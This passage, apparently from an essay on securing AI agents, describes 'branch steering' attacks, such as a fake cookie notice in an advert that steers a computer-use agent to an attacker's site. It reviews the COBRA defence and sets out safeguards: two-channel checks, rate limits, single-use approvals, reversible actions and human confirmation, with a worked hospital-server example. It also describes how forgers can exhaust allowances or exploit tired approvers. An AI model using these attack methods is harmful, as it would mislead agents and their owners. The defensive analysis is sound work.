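Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this attack "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for many situations. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. If one branch handles cookie notices, for example, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent will follow its plan, click on the notice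 and land on the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for such attacks. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the two-model design. The paper's system, COBRA, sets limits for each branch before the agent encounters any outside data. A branch might allow the agent to contact one website and submit one kind of form. If a critical value has no trusted source, COBRA asks the user for it. No attack on COBRA succeeded, and it kept 97% of the two-model design's performance on harmless tasks.

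The researchers reported zero successful attacks, but they counted an attack as successful only if the agent's action broke the limits for the branch it was on. This shows that COBRA enforces its limits. A false value could still send the agent down the wrong branch without breaking that branch's limits. Zingrillo and colleagues describe a related gap in online shopping. If the checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review can imitate it. COBRA also fell further behind an ordinary agent on a broader set of 361 desktop tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8% of them, compared with 51.0% for the ordinary agent with the same model.

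Separating data from decisions limits the attacker to actions in the agent's plan, instead of any action its tools allow. This is a large gain for an office assistant with access to email, files and payments. It does much less for a machine whose only important decision is whether to brake or whether to shut something down, because the action the attacker wants is already in the plan.

### Limiting the action itself

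An owner who can't rule out a false trigger can still limit the harm it does. One way is to let the machine act only when two channels agree, using channels that an attacker can't reach at the same time. As with requiring a camera and lidar to agree, this makes the machine harder to trick but also makes it miss more real emergencies.

The channels also have to be separate in practice. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen image with the web page's code, but an attacker who supplies an advertisement controls part of both and could make them match.

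A rate limit caps the total harm. If an agent may make at most 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each, forged claims can cost its owner no more than £1,000 a day. However, a forger can use up the allowance early in the day and leave genuine customers without refunds. The agent should therefore pass claims beyond the limit to a person rather than reject them.

Permissions can also expire, which protects against old evidence but not against newly forged evidence. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order waits in a queue after approval. If new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit in the meantime, a gateway rejects the order because it carries an outdated version number. In *From Evidence to Effect*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which each approval works only once and only for one exact version of a file. When they removed the single-use rule, replayed approvals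 caused 12 unsafe actions in 120 test cases, but with all the checks in place there were none.

Where possible, the machine's first response should be one that its owner can undo, such as holding a payment for an hour. This gives people time to find the forgery before the harm becomes permanent. But undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences. A server can come back online within seconds, but that won't reverse any harm to a patient who missed a dose of medicine during the outage.

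### When a person should confirm

Asking a person first costs time, and the person may also give the wrong answer. Suppose the person catches a fraction g of false alarms and wrongly rejects a fraction r of genuine ones, and that a delayed response to a real emergency does extra harm D. With p again the chance that the alarm is genuine, and C_FP and C_FN the costs of a false alarm and a miss, asking is better than acting at once if

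(1 − p) × g × C_FP > p × [(1 − r) × D + r × C_FN].

In a car that is about to crash, the delay is almost as harmful as not braking, so D is close to C_FN and asking is pointless. By contrast, waiting until the afternoon to act on a supplier's request to change its bank details does little harm, and an employee can telephone the supplier on a number the company already has.

The value of g depends on what the person can find out that the machine cannot. An air traffic controller has radar, and a technician can inspect the server itself. Someone who reads only the agent's summary of a forged log has no independent evidence and will probably approve the action. The agent also has to ask a person about the right cases. The emergency dispatch gate doesn't meet this requirement, because a well-written forgery could bypass it.

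Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that attackers can exploit the approval process itself. They can act when staff are overloaded with alerts or tired from approving many small changes. Someone who receives 60 requests an hour has at most a minute for each. Constant interruptions can also lead people to disable a safeguard, as most pilots did in a simulator after repeated false collision warnings. Owners should therefore require confirmation only for a few serious actions, and give the approver evidence from a source the attacker is unlikely to control.

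### A hospital server

Dykstra describes how an attacker could shape the signals that reach a cyber-defence agent until it blocks a legitimate service. Suppose a hospital has such an agent, which may disconnect the server that holds its medication records when a network monitor reports an intrusion. All the figures that follow are invented:

- At night, a technician needs 30 minutes to investigate an alert.
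- A separate sensor on the server confirms 80% of real intrusions, five minutes after the alert, and misses the rest.
- The forger can fool the network monitor but not the sensor on the server.

With no limit, the agent disconnects the server at the first alert and leaves it offline until the technician checks it. Under a two-channel rule, the agent waits for the sensor to confirm the alert before disconnecting the server. Under a short reversible isolation, the agent disconnects the server at once but reconnects it after ten minutes unless the sensor confirms the intrusion. In all three cases, the technician also receives the alert and can disconnect the server after 30 minutes. The last row of the table shows what happens if only the technician may disconnect the server.

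| Rule | Forged alert: time offline | Real intrusion: average time the intruder stays connected |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Two channels | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Ten-minute isolation | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Technician decides | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |

The 10-minute figure for the two-channel rule is the average of 5 minutes in 80% of intrusions and 30 minutes in the other 20%. With the ten-minute isolation, the intruder regains access only in the 20% of intrusions that the sensor misses, and then has 20 minutes before the technician acts.

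If a minute with an intruder connected is ten times as harmful as a minute without the server, the best rule depends on the number of forged alerts per real intrusion. Acting without a limit does the least harm when there are fewer than two, the ten-minute isolation when there are between two and six, and the two-channel rule when there are more than six. Waiting for the technician is always worse than the two-channel rule in this example, because both ignore the forged alert but the technician is slower.

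A forger could get around the ten-minute rule by sending a new alert every ten minutes, keeping the server offline until the technician intervened. The hospital could allow only one ten-minute isolation a day and require both channels after that, which would limit the forger to ten minutes of disruption a day. An intruder could use up the allowance with a forged alert before the real attack, but the hospital could still isolate the server if both channels reported the attack.

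An intruder could also stay inactive during the isolation, leaving the sensor with nothing to detect. If that reduced the sensor's success rate during isolation from 80% to 50%, the intruder would stay connected for an average of 10 minutes, as under the two-channel rule. The isolation would then have no benefit to offset the disruption from forged alerts. The hospital should therefore test whether its sensor can still recognise an inactive intruder.

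The agent also needs a limit that covers combinations of actions. If it may disconnect either the main server or its backup, two forged alerts could make it disconnect both and leave the wards without any records. The limit should forbid the agent to disconnect both at once. The hospital could also keep a recent, read-only copy of the medication records on each ward, so that a successful forgery would do less harm to patients.
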